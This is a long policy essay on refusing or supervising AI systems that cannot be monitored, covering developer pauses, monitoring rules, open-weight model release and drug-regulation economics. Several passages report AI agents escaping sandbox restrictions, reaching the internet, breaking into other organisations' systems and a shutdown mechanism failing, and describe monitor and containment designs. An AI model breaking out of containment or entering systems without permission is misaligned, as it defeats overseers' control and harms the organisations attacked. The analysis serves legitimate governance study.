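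Testers might also examine a model's internal activity instead of relying on its behaviour. OpenAI already monitors this activity in its models with detectors. These could expose an agent that was only pretending to cooperate, if researchers knew which patterns indicate pretence. According to Rosenbacke and colleagues, a scientific panel set up by the UN has warned that today's safeguards may fail once AI systems can understand and plan around them.

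The proposal would also be difficult to put into practice, because a regulator would have to define "sufficiently capable" before the agent existed, and a ban in one country would leave developers elsewhere free to build it. Amodei would wait. He thinks AI currently calls for something like aviation regulation, but that more aggressive measures may be necessary if the most powerful systems come to resemble material for nuclear weapons. Waiting is sensible if someone can recognise when that change has happened, but if Cohen and colleagues are right, tests may not show it.

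### OpenAI's eleven-day pause

OpenAI had already slowed model development once in the summer of 2026, after agents in one of its evaluations broke into another company's systems. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, OpenAI announced that it had suspended reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to deploy. Engineers used the time to secure its research systems and extend its monitoring. The company's largest planned reinforcement learning run stayed on hold.

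On 20 September an agent in a training run got round OpenAI's restrictions and reached the public internet. OpenAI stopped that run, then paused all other training and evaluation of its most capable models, and any use of them with tools. In an explanation quoted in IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models after agent bypasses internet restrictions* (2026), the company said it had assumed in its safety case that the model could not reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect it if it did. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reported that a mechanism for shutting the model down had also failed.

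OpenAI paused the other runs because the argument for running them relied on the same restrictions, which had just failed. It did not claim that the models in those runs had misbehaved. Before restarting, OpenAI had to confirm that it had closed the gap in its controls, and testers had to attack the system again. This is one of the few clear cases of a developer refusing to run its own models because it could not adequately supervise them.

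Work resumed on 1 October. Three weeks later, *Securing our frontier model training environment* described the company's new defences. Engineers had built an offline environment for models to work in, inside several layers of isolation, and OpenAI's strongest models had tried to break out. In November, *Managing frontier AI risk* reported that frontier training ran with no live internet access and that a central system could stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order.

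OpenAI also introduced one review before a model moves from research to internal use, and another before release. The first review addresses a gap in most government proposals, which concentrate on public release even though staff may give a new model access to the company's code and computers long before any customer sees it.

Rosenbacke and colleagues argue that a power to stop is "a claim, not a fact" if nobody has used or tested it. OpenAI has now used its power to stop several times, which set its research back considerably. But OpenAI itself chose the conditions for restarting and decided when it had met them.

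Anthropic took a different view of the August pause, arguing that its own guardrails prevented the kind of misbehaviour that might call for one, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Its records give some reason for caution. Rosenbacke and colleagues report that Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of its own evaluations and eventually found four incidents in which its models had reached the internet and entered real organisations' systems without permission. That is a tiny fraction, but one such incident can do serious damage, and the search may have missed incidents that the searchers did not know how to recognise.

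### Rules that make monitoring a condition

OpenAI's August rules are the clearest example of a developer making monitoring a condition of use. They require automated monitoring whenever a model at least as capable as one called Sol uses tools during reinforcement learning or evaluation. For Astra, a stronger model that might have reached the company's "Critical" level of cyber capability, they require monitoring for all tool use.

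Detectors check the model's internal activity at every step and pass anything worrying to more powerful automated investigators. These examine what the model did and, where available, its reasoning. If they find a likely breach of a critical security boundary, they alert the safety, security and research teams. The teams should pause the activity unless they can establish conclusively within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring adds about 20 percent to the computing needed to run the monitored models.

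The company aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of its system detecting a concern. If the teams then take their full half-hour, the model may run for an hour after detection before anyone orders it stopped. Making the shutdown itself a few seconds faster would make little difference. This supervision is adequate only if the model cannot do irreparable damage in that hour, so containment matters as much as the alert.

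These rules govern OpenAI's own research. Developers' published frameworks for deciding on releases are less definite. The 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework required the company to have sufficient safeguards before releasing a highly capable model, and treated monitoring as one of several possible safeguards. Axios reported in August 2026 that OpenAI was rewriting the framework.

In 2025, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy set conditions for deploying a model that needed its third level of protection. The company had to show that it would promptly find and fix successful attacks on the model's safeguards, and decide in advance what evidence would show that the risk was staying within limits. If the model was going to run on a partner's systems, Anthropic had to document how it would meet the same standards there. A deployment that hid misuse from the company would have had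 trouble meeting these conditions, although the policy had no separate rule against it.

Google DeepMind came closest to discussing a model that cannot be supervised. The February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework proposed automated monitoring of models' written reasoning as an initial defence against models that might undermine human control. It added that further measures might be needed once a model could reason effectively in ways that nobody could monitor. Researchers were still working out what those measures would be, and Google did not promise to withhold such a model until they had finished.

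Contracts can be firmer than frameworks. Anthropic, for example, requires customers of Fable 5 to let it keep their data. *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) describes a contract that lets the US department use OpenAI's models only through the cloud, not on devices in the field. OpenAI runs its own safety systems and keeps its security-cleared staff involved. The company says these terms let it check that the department is respecting the agreed limits. A developer that publishes a model's weights would lose that ability.

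A cloud-only clause is a modest refusal because it excludes only the uses that the developer could not observe. Its effect depends on whether the developer is willing to enforce it against a valuable customer. The public is also unlikely to find out whether classified work stays within the limits.

### Supervising the company instead of the model

A decision made at release comes too late for a model that the developer's staff already use, and it doesn't cover later versions. Standing supervision would address both problems by giving an outside authority continuous access to a developer's work, much as bank supervisors follow a bank from year to year. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) makes the related argument that rules should apply to the largest developers as companies, rather than be triggered by the properties of individual models.

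Under Anthropic's and OpenAI's proposals, an authority could learn that a developer was unable to supervise its models, but neither proposal would let it refuse them for that reason. Anthropic would have companies certify each year that they had followed their safety frameworks, publish a risk report at least every six months, and report critical safety incidents within 15 days. The risk reports would cover models used only inside the company if they were substantially riskier than those on sale. OpenAI would have certified outsiders periodically assess powerful internal deployments and the developer's own monitoring.

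Some of this may begin without a law. In September 2026 Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators permanent access equivalent to an employee's, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised the same first step. Rosenbacke and colleagues think access is not enough and want a supervisor with authority to stop work. They suggest that a developer first publish who holds each power, then sign a contract giving an outsider the authority to stop work, and that a law eventually make the arrangement binding. They note that bank supervision also began with agreements. The collapse of BCCI, years after supervisors had recognised the danger, is a warning against moving through these stages slowly.

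A developer may also build models faster than its supervisor can check them. If the developer finishes a new model every two months and the supervisor needs three months to check each one, after a year the developer will have built six models and the supervisor will have checked four. Rosenbacke and colleagues want companies to publish both the development time and the checking time so that everyone can see the gap. The supervisor could hire more people or check some models less thoroughly. Otherwise the developer would have to wait, which means the supervisor would be refusing deployments until it finished its checks.

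Assessing frontier models is more manageable because few companies build them. Khan counts roughly five frontier laboratories and suggests that government assessors might be quicker and more independent than a new private assessment industry. Anthropic sees a risk that developers will shop around for lenient evaluators, and proposes that agencies rate the evaluators and assign highly rated ones at random in the most important cases.

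A supervisor also needs a right to access the models it supervises. Britain's AI Security Institute tests American models before release because the developers allow it. Officials fear that creating a new regulator could end that access, according to a *Guardian* report that Constantin cites. If they are right, the institute's access depends on its having no power over these companies.

If a developer cannot observe how its customers run a model, an inspector in its offices cannot either, even with full legal powers. The inspector could still hold back that product, or require a version that runs where the developer can monitor it, while letting the rest of the company's work continue.

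## Models released with open weights

The developer of an open-weight model publishes its trained parameters, so anyone can download the model, run it on their own machines and alter it. Two Chinese companies, Z.ai and Moonshot AI, have released some of the most capable models this way. Open weights are the hardest case for the principle, because publication removes most of the developer's power to supervise the model, and many of the benefits of publication come from the developer no longer having that power.

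### What the developer gives up

A developer that hosts a model on its own servers can watch for misuse, cut off a customer, fix a fault for everyone at once and withdraw the model. Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, point out that the developer loses all these powers over downloaded copies. The loss is permanent because, although a developer can later publish a private model, it can't take back weights that are already on other people's computers.

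Other people can still supervise their own copies. Suppose a hospital runs an open-weight model on its own servers to summarise patients' notes.

| | Developer hosting the model | Developer after publishing the weights | Hospital running its own copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| See how people use it | Yes | No | Yes, for its own staff |
| Fix a fault | Yes, for all users | Can offer a new version but cannot make anyone install it | Yes, in its own copy |
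| Cut off someone who misuses it | Yes | No | Yes, among its own staff |
| Withdraw it | Yes | Can stop offering it, but existing copies remain | Yes, its own copy |

Unlike a customer of a closed model, the hospital can be sure of keeping the version it tested. As Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) notes in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, no supplier can change or retire a model that a user has downloaded. But the hospital sees only its own cases. If another hospital discovers that the model confuses two drugs, nobody has a list of users to warn. And a corrected version helps only those who choose to install it, according to *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, which Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) wrote for Z.ai and Concordia AI, an AI safety organisation.

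A criminal running the same model could also monitor it and switch it off, but has no wish to. An authority should therefore treat the release and the hospital's use as separate deployments, and it could approve the hospital's use while objecting to the release. Manheim and Homewood count legal liability as a form of oversight after the event. Some of that liability remains after the weights are published, because courts can still punish people for what they do with a model, but investigators would first have to find those people without any records from the developer.

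Developers can still learn indirectly about how a released model is used. Tse and colleagues suggest studying misuse of similar hosted models, examining altered versions that people post publicly, and sharing warnings with other developers. They accept that none of this restores the developer's ability to observe use directly.

### Small models and the strict version

Farmers in East Africa can point a phone at a cassava leaf and get a diagnosis without a signal, because the model is small enough to run on the handset. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) gives this as an example of what open models make possible. Nobody could monitor such a model on every phone or recall it, so the strict version of the principle would forbid its release, along with every other open-weight release.

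The conditional version would allow the cassava model, since a wrong diagnosis might cause a farmer to lose part of a crop but could not credibly lead to severe harm. Under the presumptive version, the developer would bear the burden of proof, which should be easy to meet for a program that only recognises leaf diseases. Toh and Jain similarly accept open weights for weak models because even an altered copy can do little damage.

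The developer of a frontier model would find the presumption much harder to overcome. The developer tests one model, but other people will alter it, and the results don't carry over to the altered versions. Tse and colleagues therefore want developers to assess the most dangerous thing that a well-resourced group could make from the weights, which means the safety case would have to cover models that do not exist yet.

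A developer's best argument may be that the model never learned the dangerous material. Tse and colleagues cite studies in which researchers filtered hazardous content out of the training data. The resulting models were much harder to turn to harmful purposes than models corrected after training, and they did no worse on unrelated tasks. However, a user can supply the missing information, and researchers don't yet know which training material produces which abilities. Filtering is probably least useful against cyberattacks, which require much the same skills as ordinary programming.

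### The case for release

Outside researchers can examine an open-weight model without asking its developer. For *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), CAISI, the US government's testing body, downloaded the weights of an earlier Z.ai model and ran the model on its own servers. Some safety research, including work on what happens inside a model, requires access to the weights.

Privacy and independence matter most to organisations that cannot accept a supplier's terms. A bank that is not allowed to let Anthropic keep its prompts could run an open-weight model without sending the developer anything. The developer also could not switch that model off, the way Anthropic switched off Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. Mozilla also describes a New Zealand broadcaster that is building speech models for te reo Māori, a language with almost no commercial market. The licence keeps the recordings with the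 communities that gave them.

Open models also put pressure on prices. Mozilla found in September 2026 that the best open model scored three points below the best closed model on a general index and cost 60 percent as much. Attackers can save money too. In AISI's tests, a long simulated cyberattack cost an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2, compared with roughly $85 with the closed models that performed about as well.

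Many of these benefits do not require the strongest model. Farmers and broadcasters can manage with a much smaller one, which weakens the case for publishing frontier weights. The benefits to research and competition are harder to preserve with smaller models, because safety researchers need to study the most capable systems, and a weak rival does little to keep a closed developer's prices down. Tse and colleagues suggest letting approved users download the weights. That would keep much of the research benefit, but the developer would again choose who gets access, and a single leak would amount to an open release.

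### How far open models trail closed ones

Open models lag behind closed ones. AISI argues that defenders with access to the best closed systems can use this delay to prepare before attackers get similar abilities without the safeguards.

The research group Epoch AI and Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, estimated how far open-weight models lag in general ability. AISI measured the lag for cyberattacks, as did Epoch's Barry in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*.

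| Estimate | Ability | Open-weight models | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | General | The most capable since January 2026 | 4 months on average |
| Raschka | General | Kimi K3.1 Pro, the leader in December 2026 | 93 days |
| Raschka | General | Amazon Ergo, the American leader in December 2026 | 177 days |
| AISI | Cyber | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | 4–7 months |
| Barry | Cyber | GLM-5.3 | 6–7 months |

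AISI had found a delay of 6 to 10 months for open models released between January and September 2025, so on its tests the gap had narrowed. Barry's figure is for a later model but comes from a different index, so it does not show that the gap has widened again. Raschka compared open models only with publicly available closed ones, and notes that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier in private.

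The gap in dangerous biological knowledge between open and closed models was already small in 2025. Before releasing its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b that August, OpenAI tested it on the practical know-how and troubleshooting that biological work requires. It scored 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's best closed model, according to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026), and other leading open models did about as well. The best models came within five points of OpenAI's estimate for human experts. These results suggest that keeping the closed models closed would withhold little of this knowledge, though the test doesn't show that a novice could make a weapon.

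Defenders against cyberattacks may still have some time. On 1 December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that the two closed OpenAI models, tested with their cyber safeguards off, had broken into its hardest simulated network in every completed run. If open models stay four to seven months behind closed ones, someone could publish one with that ability in the first half of 2027. AISI has cautioned that its earlier measurements do not predict whether open models will match the latest jumps in ability.

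### Open models in real attacks

In a November post, *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warned of "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September 2026. The attackers use software that was originally designed for testing an organisation's own defences and lets AI agents search a network for weaknesses. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the NCSC attributed the lower cost of attacks largely to the spread of this software, combined with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". The resellers sell illicit access to models that developers host.

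This is good official evidence that attackers use open models, but it does not show how many attacks depended on them. An attacker without an open model might have bought access to a closed one from a reseller. The closed model's developer would at least have had a chance to notice the misuse and close the account.

The NCSC also found that the attackers exploited no new weaknesses and that good security practice would prevent nearly everything it had seen. Attacks like these probably don't require a frontier model. A ban on publishing weights that covered only the strongest models might therefore have stopped few of them, though it could still help against attacks on better-defended targets.

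Z.ai released the weights of its GLM-5.3 model on 28 August, just before the rise began. The timing suggests a possible link, but older open models were already available, and Martin names six of the attack programs but none of the models behind them. Defenders use open models as well. Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, used them when OpenAI's agents attacked it in July, according to The Decoder.

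### What GLM-5.3 added

The marginal-risk test measures how much danger a release adds to what is already available. If a model only offers what people can easily get elsewhere, refusing the release will prevent little harm. The test fits well with the conditional version, which requires a credible case that supervision would make a difference.

GLM-5.3 is a useful example because its developer, Z.ai, recognised the danger. According to KIberblick's *GLM-5.3* (2026), Z.ai announced the model on 14 August but held back the weights, explaining that the model had become better at finding security flaws than planned and needed more work first. It published the weights two weeks later.

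ExploitBench is one measure of what the model added. It tests how far a model can get in turning known flaws in part of the Chrome browser into working attacks. The scores for GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 come from *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), and those for the closed models from CAISI's report on GLM-5.2. Z.ai supplied the score for GLM-5.3.

| Model | Availability | Score |
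|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Open weights | 24% |
| Kimi K3 | Open weights | 32% |
| GPT-5.5 | Closed, on public release | 41% |
| GLM-5.3 | Open weights | 54% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Closed, for selected defenders | 57% |

The test set-ups may have differed, although Z.ai's own score for GLM-5.2 was also 24 percent. GLM-5.3 added a great deal of ability over earlier open models but little over the best closed ones. KIberblick reports that Z.ai's figures put it slightly ahead of Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol at finding flaws but behind both at exploiting them.

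The marginal risk of GLM-5.3 should be measured against the other models an attacker could actually use. Anthropic had limited Mythos Preview to trusted defenders. Closed models on general release had safeguards, and their developers could cut off access. By this standard, the marginal risk was substantial. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) found GLM-5.3's safeguards easy to bypass in simulated tests. They also judged that the model significantly increased the abilities available to attackers, though they accepted that defenders could benefit too. They wrote for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai and sells closed models.

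Tse and colleagues, some of whom work for Z.ai, present the same release as an example of careful staging. Z.ai first let vetted security partners evaluate the model in controlled settings, then widened access, and finally published the weights. Both accounts may be accurate. The staging gave some defenders a short head start, but it didn't give anyone control over the model after the weights were published.

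The cost of running GLM-5.3 reduces the danger somewhat. KIberblick puts the minimum requirement at 217 gigabytes, far beyond an ordinary laptop. That would discourage casual users, but a criminal group could rent the necessary hardware.

Under the conditional version, an authority with power over Z.ai could have allowed it to sell access to GLM-5.3 from its own servers but barred it from publishing the weights. Z.ai would have kept its customers and its ability to cut them off. Defenders who needed a private copy would not have had one, and the authority would have had to weigh that loss against the attacks it hoped to prevent.

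The marginal-risk test can let total risk build up when releases follow one another quickly. Suppose a regulator approves any model that raises the risk of misuse by no more than 5 percent over the models already available. After 14 releases that each add the full 5 percent, the risk will have almost doubled, though every model passed. Tse and colleagues recognise this problem and want developers to review the cumulative trend. A regulator could also compare each new model with those available on a fixed date, so that one developer's release would not automatically raise the baseline for the next.

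They also recommend lighter checks for models well below the closed frontier. That is reasonable while frontier models are not very dangerous. As the frontier advances, a model a year behind it may be able to do things that alarmed governments when a closed model first did them.

### The law on open weights

Article 53 of the EU's AI Act exempts developers who release general-purpose models under a free and open-source licence from some documentation duties, provided they publish the weights and information about the model's architecture and use. They must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. The exemption does not cover models with systemic risk. A company that builds a hiring tool on an open model must meet the Act's rules for high-risk systems.

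To be exempt, a model needs a free and open-source licence as well as published weights. TechInformed reports that Moonshot released Kimi K3 under a custom licence, and KIberblick notes that GLM-5.3 does not use the permissive MIT licence. Whether such licences qualify depends on what they restrict.

The European Commission can request a recall, but this achieves little once the weights are published. The Commission would need to act before then, and the Act gives it no routine opportunity to do so.

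In the United States, the Commerce Department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration considered restricting open weights in 2024. According to Toh and Jain, it concluded that the evidence did not yet justify restrictions, but that the government should build the capacity to monitor open-weight models and to act as they became more capable. Two years later, according to Mozilla, Washington "debated a ban and declined it", and the executive order of June 2026 imposed no licensing.

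Present practice is still close to the 2024 recommendation. CAISI published its assessment of GLM-5.2 about three weeks after Z.ai released the weights. Its joint report with AISI on Kimi K3 appeared four days before Moonshot's target date for releasing that model's weights. The agencies found that Kimi K3 completed a simulated attack on a small, weakly defended network in one of ten attempts, and that its safeguards did not stop it from trying. Both agencies had monitored the model, but neither had the power to block its release, and Moonshot later published the weights.

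An American ban would have applied to Amazon but not to the Chinese companies Moonshot and Z.ai. By Raschka's measure, Amazon's open model was about three months behind the best Chinese one in December 2026. The US government could still forbid American companies to host or use particular weights. This would make the weights harder to obtain in the United States but would not stop people using copies elsewhere.

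## Whether the principle stifles useful technology

A regulator that refuses a useful product harms the people who would have used it. Economists have tried to measure that harm for medicines since the 1970s, and their work is probably the best guide to how much harm refusing unsupervisable AI would do. Critics also argue that refusal stops people from learning how to supervise a technology, protects human practices that may be worse than the AI, favours large firms and drives developers abroad.

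### When refusing costs more than it saves

Suppose a company wants to release an AI system that provides 10 units of benefit but has a probability p of causing a disaster with a loss of 1,000 units. Supervision costs 2 units and prevents 80 percent of the loss, because someone notices the problem and steps in. On average, releasing the system is worth 10 − 1,000p without supervision and 8 − 200p with it. Refusing to release it is worth zero.

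| Probability of disaster | Released without supervision | Released with supervision |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 9 | 7.8 |
| 0.005 | 5 | 7 |
| 0.02 | −10 | 4 |
| 0.05 | −40 | −2 |

An unsupervised release breaks even when p equals the benefit divided by the loss, or 0.01. At p = 0.02, the release has a negative expected value without supervision and a positive one with it, so an authority should require supervision and refuse the system if nobody can provide it. At p = 0.005, supervision is still worthwhile, but refusing the system when nobody can supervise it gives up an expected net benefit of 5.

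The strict version of the principle refuses the unsupervised system at every value of p. The conditional version does much better because it refuses only where supervision would change the release from net harmful to net beneficial, which in this example is when p is between 0.01 and 0.04. Above 0.04, even a supervised release does more harm than good, and below 0.0025, the burden of supervision outweighs its benefit.

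Sometimes supervision will become available later. At p = 0.005, waiting for a supervised release worth 7 is better than an unsupervised release worth 5 only if the delay removes less than two sevenths of the supervised release's value. If each year of delay removes a tenth of the remaining value, waiting is worthwhile for three years but not four. A ten-year wait, as long as the period of bitcoin fund refusals, would reduce the 7 to about 2.4.

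The company might do better still by releasing the system now and adding supervision when it is ready, provided the danger is spread over the system's life. The company loses that option if it publishes the weights.

### The patients who went without

An AI regulator would face more pressure over approving harmful systems than over rejecting useful ones, as drug regulators do. Newspapers can name the victims of a bad drug, but not the people who die because a good one was rejected. *A Deadly Caution* (2015), an essay from the American free-market foundation FEE, calls these unseen deaths an "invisible graveyard". In the 1970s, FDA commissioner Alexander Schmidt complained that Congress had held countless hearings to criticise drug approvals but, as far as the agency could discover, none to investigate a failure to approve. Seidman's *The Politics of Policy Analysis* quotes this complaint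 in an account of the disputes that followed a 1962 change in the law.

After thalidomide, a sedative, caused birth defects, mostly abroad, Congress required drug makers to prove that new drugs worked, not only that they were safe. In 1973 the economist Sam Peltzman estimated the law's effect on the number of new drugs. Using data from 1948 to 1962, he related the number of new drugs to earlier demand for medicines, then projected that relationship forward. *Peltzman Revisited* (Mulligan, 2021) reports his estimate that the law had cut the number of new drugs from 41 a year to 16.

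Peltzman's evidence suggests that the missing drugs would not have been mostly worthless. He reasoned that if makers had been fooling doctors into prescribing useless drugs before 1962, sales of those drugs would have fallen as doctors found out, but he saw little sign of this. According to Seidman, Peltzman estimated that the law saved consumers about $100 million a year on ineffective drugs but cost them $300–400 million in lost drugs and information, and another $50 million from reduced competition. The net loss was comparable to a tax of 5 to 10 percent on prescriptions.

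The law did do damage, but Peltzman probably overstated it. The main weakness of his analysis is that he blamed the law for the whole shortfall. Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas, in *Estimating the Effects of Regulation on Innovation*, listed other possible causes. Researchers might have already made the easier discoveries, thalidomide might have made firms and doctors cautious whatever the law said, and safety tests were becoming more elaborate anyway. Grabowski and his colleagues compared the United States with Britain, where regulation was looser but these other causes should also have applied. Between 1960–61 and 1966–70, the number of new drugs per dollar of research fell about sixfold in the United States and threefold in Britain. They concluded that the law had raised the cost of a new drug by a factor of 1.8 to 2.3, which accounted for more than a third of the total increase.

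Peltzman had a harder time in the Senate. The FDA testified in 1973 that the number of important new drugs had hardly changed in 22 years, and he later replied that the agency's idea of "important" was subjective. Senator Gaylord Nelson repeatedly challenged him to name one valuable drug that Americans could not get. Peltzman, who was not a pharmacologist, declined to name one and said his case depended just as much on drugs that nobody had developed. People harmed by the absence of a drug are usually hard to identify, and Nelson's challenge did not refute Peltzman's estimate.

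William Wardell, a pharmacologist, compared the drugs introduced in Britain and the United States from 1962 to 1971, examined the medical evidence on most of them, and concluded that the United States had lost more than it gained by being more cautious. Seidman also reports that one FDA official with the power to block heart drugs distrusted the companies so much that the agency approved no new heart drugs between 1968 and 1972. In 1974 the head of the FDA's drugs bureau withdrew the agency's earlier denials that American patients were missing out.

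Moving quickly can also harm people. Daniel Carpenter of Harvard found that drugs approved just before the FDA's deadlines were more likely to have safety problems later. KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines* reports that Carpenter corrected some errors the FDA had pointed out and stood by his conclusion. In the corrected figures, the 88 drugs approved near a deadline between 1993 and 2005 had a 15 percent chance of a severe safety warning or similar action.

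None of this research measured the losses from requiring supervision. Peltzman studied a rule requiring proof before sale, so his results count mainly against the presumptive version of the principle, which requires similar proof from anyone whose product nobody can supervise. Wardell proposed relying less on an all-or-nothing decision before sale and more on surveillance afterwards, which is conditional approval. Conditional approval can also keep people from a useful product, as it did with clozapine, but it gives regulators an option besides full approval and refusal.

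### How strict approval should be

Drug regulators conventionally limit the risk of approving a useless drug to 2.5 percent. A lower limit lets through fewer useless drugs but rejects more good ones, unless the maker runs a larger and slower trial. In *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?*, Montazerhodjat and the financial economist Andrew Lo (2015) looked for the limit and trial size that would minimise the total expected harm to patients.

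They scored the severity of each disease by the deaths and disability it caused in the United States. Pancreatic cancer scored 0.71 and the side effects of medical treatment scored 0.07, so they counted denying a pancreatic cancer patient an effective drug as about ten times as bad as giving that patient an ineffective one. They also assumed that any drug entering a trial had an even chance of working.

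| Disease | Best limit on the chance of approving a useless drug |
|---|---|
| Pancreatic cancer | 27.9% |
| Cirrhosis of the liver | 16.6% |
| Hypertensive heart disease | 8.1% |
| Diabetes | 1.3% |
| Prostate cancer | 1.2% |

The final version, *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?* (Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat, 2019), put the limit at 23.9 to 27.8 percent for pancreatic cancer and 1.2 to 1.5 percent for prostate cancer. By these limits, the FDA was far too strict about some diseases and slightly too lax about others. The equivalent for AI would be to demand less proof where people suffer badly without the product, as with a diagnostic tool for a region with no doctors.

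The pattern is more reliable than the exact numbers. If the chance that a pancreatic cancer drug works is 60 percent instead of 50, the best limit rises from 27.9 to 51.2 percent. A more lenient rule would also push that chance below 50 percent, because firms would submit worse drugs. *Incentive-Theoretic Bayesian Inference for Collaborative Science* (Bates, Jordan and colleagues, 2023) cites an estimate that firms abandon 30,000 candidate drugs for every one they take to the final stage of trials. If a final trial costs $50 million and approval brings a profit of $1 billion, a limit of 27.9 percent would let a firm enter a drug it knew to be useless and collect $279 million on average.

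Bates and colleagues show that the limit must stay below the ratio of the trial's cost to the profit, which is 5 percent here. They recommend setting the limit at a quarter of that ratio, so that at most a quarter of approved drugs would be useless. By their estimate, the FDA's usual demand for two successful trials is too strict for drugs that earn $1–10 billion and too loose for those that earn $100 billion. They therefore partly agree with the FDA's critics, but for a different reason.

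Their calculation assumes that a useless drug earns as much as a good one. *Strategic Hypothesis Testing* (2025) points out that surveillance after approval would generally expose a drug that doesn't work. If exposure cut the profit to $100 million, the useless drug would bring in $27.9 million on average, and no sensible firm would spend $50 million on the trial. Regulators can therefore be more lenient before sale if they can catch failures afterwards. The same reasoning supports asking for stronger evidence about an AI system that nobody can monitor, though it doesn't support refusing every such system.

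The FDA has become a little more flexible. Its recent draft guidance on Bayesian trials, which combine new results with earlier evidence, no longer requires the conventional error rate where the earlier evidence is informative. However, *FDA guidance on Bayesian clinical trials* (2026) notes that the first approach the draft proposes is still to calibrate a trial to that rate.

### Learning from use

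People learn how a technology fails by using it, so a regulator that waits for good supervision before allowing a technology may prevent anyone from developing that supervision. The software company Epic sold hospitals a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool looked accurate in internal checks, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms, according to *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. More internal checks might never have revealed the problem.

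But researchers could discover it only because hospitals recorded which patients turned out to have sepsis. An unsupervisable deployment, such as the waterworks program, produces no such records.

A small trial can have far more supervision than anyone could afford for general use. Three towns could run the waterworks program for a year while chemists tested the water every hour. Hourly testing would be too expensive for every town in the country, but the trial might show that one cheap sensor would catch nearly all the errors. A regulator that refused to allow general sale should still permit such a trial, because without one it might never get the evidence it needs to lift the refusal.

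The earlier example shows what a trial might be worth. Suppose nobody knows p, but there is a four-in-five chance that it is 0.001 and a one-in-five chance that it is 0.04. The average is 0.0088, just under the break-even point, so an unsupervised release is worth 1.2. If a closely watched trial could reveal p, the company would release the system in the safe case, for a gain of 9, and drop it in the dangerous one. That plan is worth 7.2 on average, 6 more than releasing without a trial, so the trial is worthwhile if it costs less than 6. An authority that looked only at the average would approve the release without a trial and miss most of the value.

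Supervised release works only if the first failure is survivable. If the damage spreads too fast for anyone to stop, supervision might avert 10 percent of the loss instead of 80. At p = 0.02, a supervised release is then worth −10, the same as an unsupervised one. The authority should refuse the system because it is dangerous, and should not let the developer think that better monitoring would change the decision.

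The risk of an irreversible loss also gives the authority a reason to delay when the estimates slightly favour release. It can refuse a system this year and approve it next year, but it can't undo a permanent loss. Delay has this advantage only if somebody is using the time to find out more.

Trials cannot provide enough evidence about the worst harms. If the loss were 1,000,000 instead of 1,000, the break-even probability would be one in 100,000. To show with 95 percent confidence that the risk was lower, a developer would need about 300,000 separate uses without a disaster, under conditions like those of the real deployment. No developer could run such a test before release, so the decision would depend on other arguments for safety and on who bears the burden of proof.

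### The human practice left in place

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein has long argued that the precautionary principle, in its strong forms, gives no guidance because both acting and not acting carry risks. Banning a technology exposes people to the harms it would have prevented, so a rule against taking unproven risks would also forbid the ban. If a regulator refuses an AI system for sorting emergency patients because nobody can supervise it, tired nurses will keep sorting them, and perhaps nobody counts their mistakes either. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, give the example of resistance to self-driving cars, which they say are safer than human drivers.

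People may also turn to something worse while they wait. Mulligan found that before the FDA approved vaccines for COVID-19, many people used remedies outside its control, which nobody had to prove safe or effective. Similarly, if an employer cannot buy an approved AI system, its staff may use an open-weight model at home, where no one sees what they do with it.

The strict version has no good reply to Sunstein. The other two can meet the objection by counting the harm the system would remove as part of its benefit. Suppose the benefit of 10 in the example leaves out a harm of 8 from human errors that the system would end. The true benefit is then 18 and the break-even point rises to 0.018, so refusing at p = 0.015, which had looked right, would be a mistake.

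Still, a machine that makes fewer errors than people on average can be more dangerous. Imagine 1,000 waterworks whose operators each make one serious dosing error every ten years. That is about 100 incidents a year. They are scattered across the country, so a neighbouring town can usually send clean water. Suppose the waterworks then all install the same program, whose only error is a fault that affects every site at once about every 20 years. The average falls to 50 incidents a year, but the fault leaves 1,000 towns needing clean water on the same day.

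Human work is often better supervised than it looks. Colleagues notice that an operator is drinking, patients complain, and employers sack people. These checks are patchy and may not work, so a regulator comparing an AI system with current practice needs to find out how often people's mistakes are discovered. In many fields, that will require a study that no one has done.

### Large firms and foreign markets

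Monitoring has fixed costs. If every developer must spend $5 million a year on it regardless of size, a company with revenue of $500 million spends 1 percent of its revenue and a start-up with revenue of $10 million spends half. The rule might then protect the large company from its most inventive rivals.

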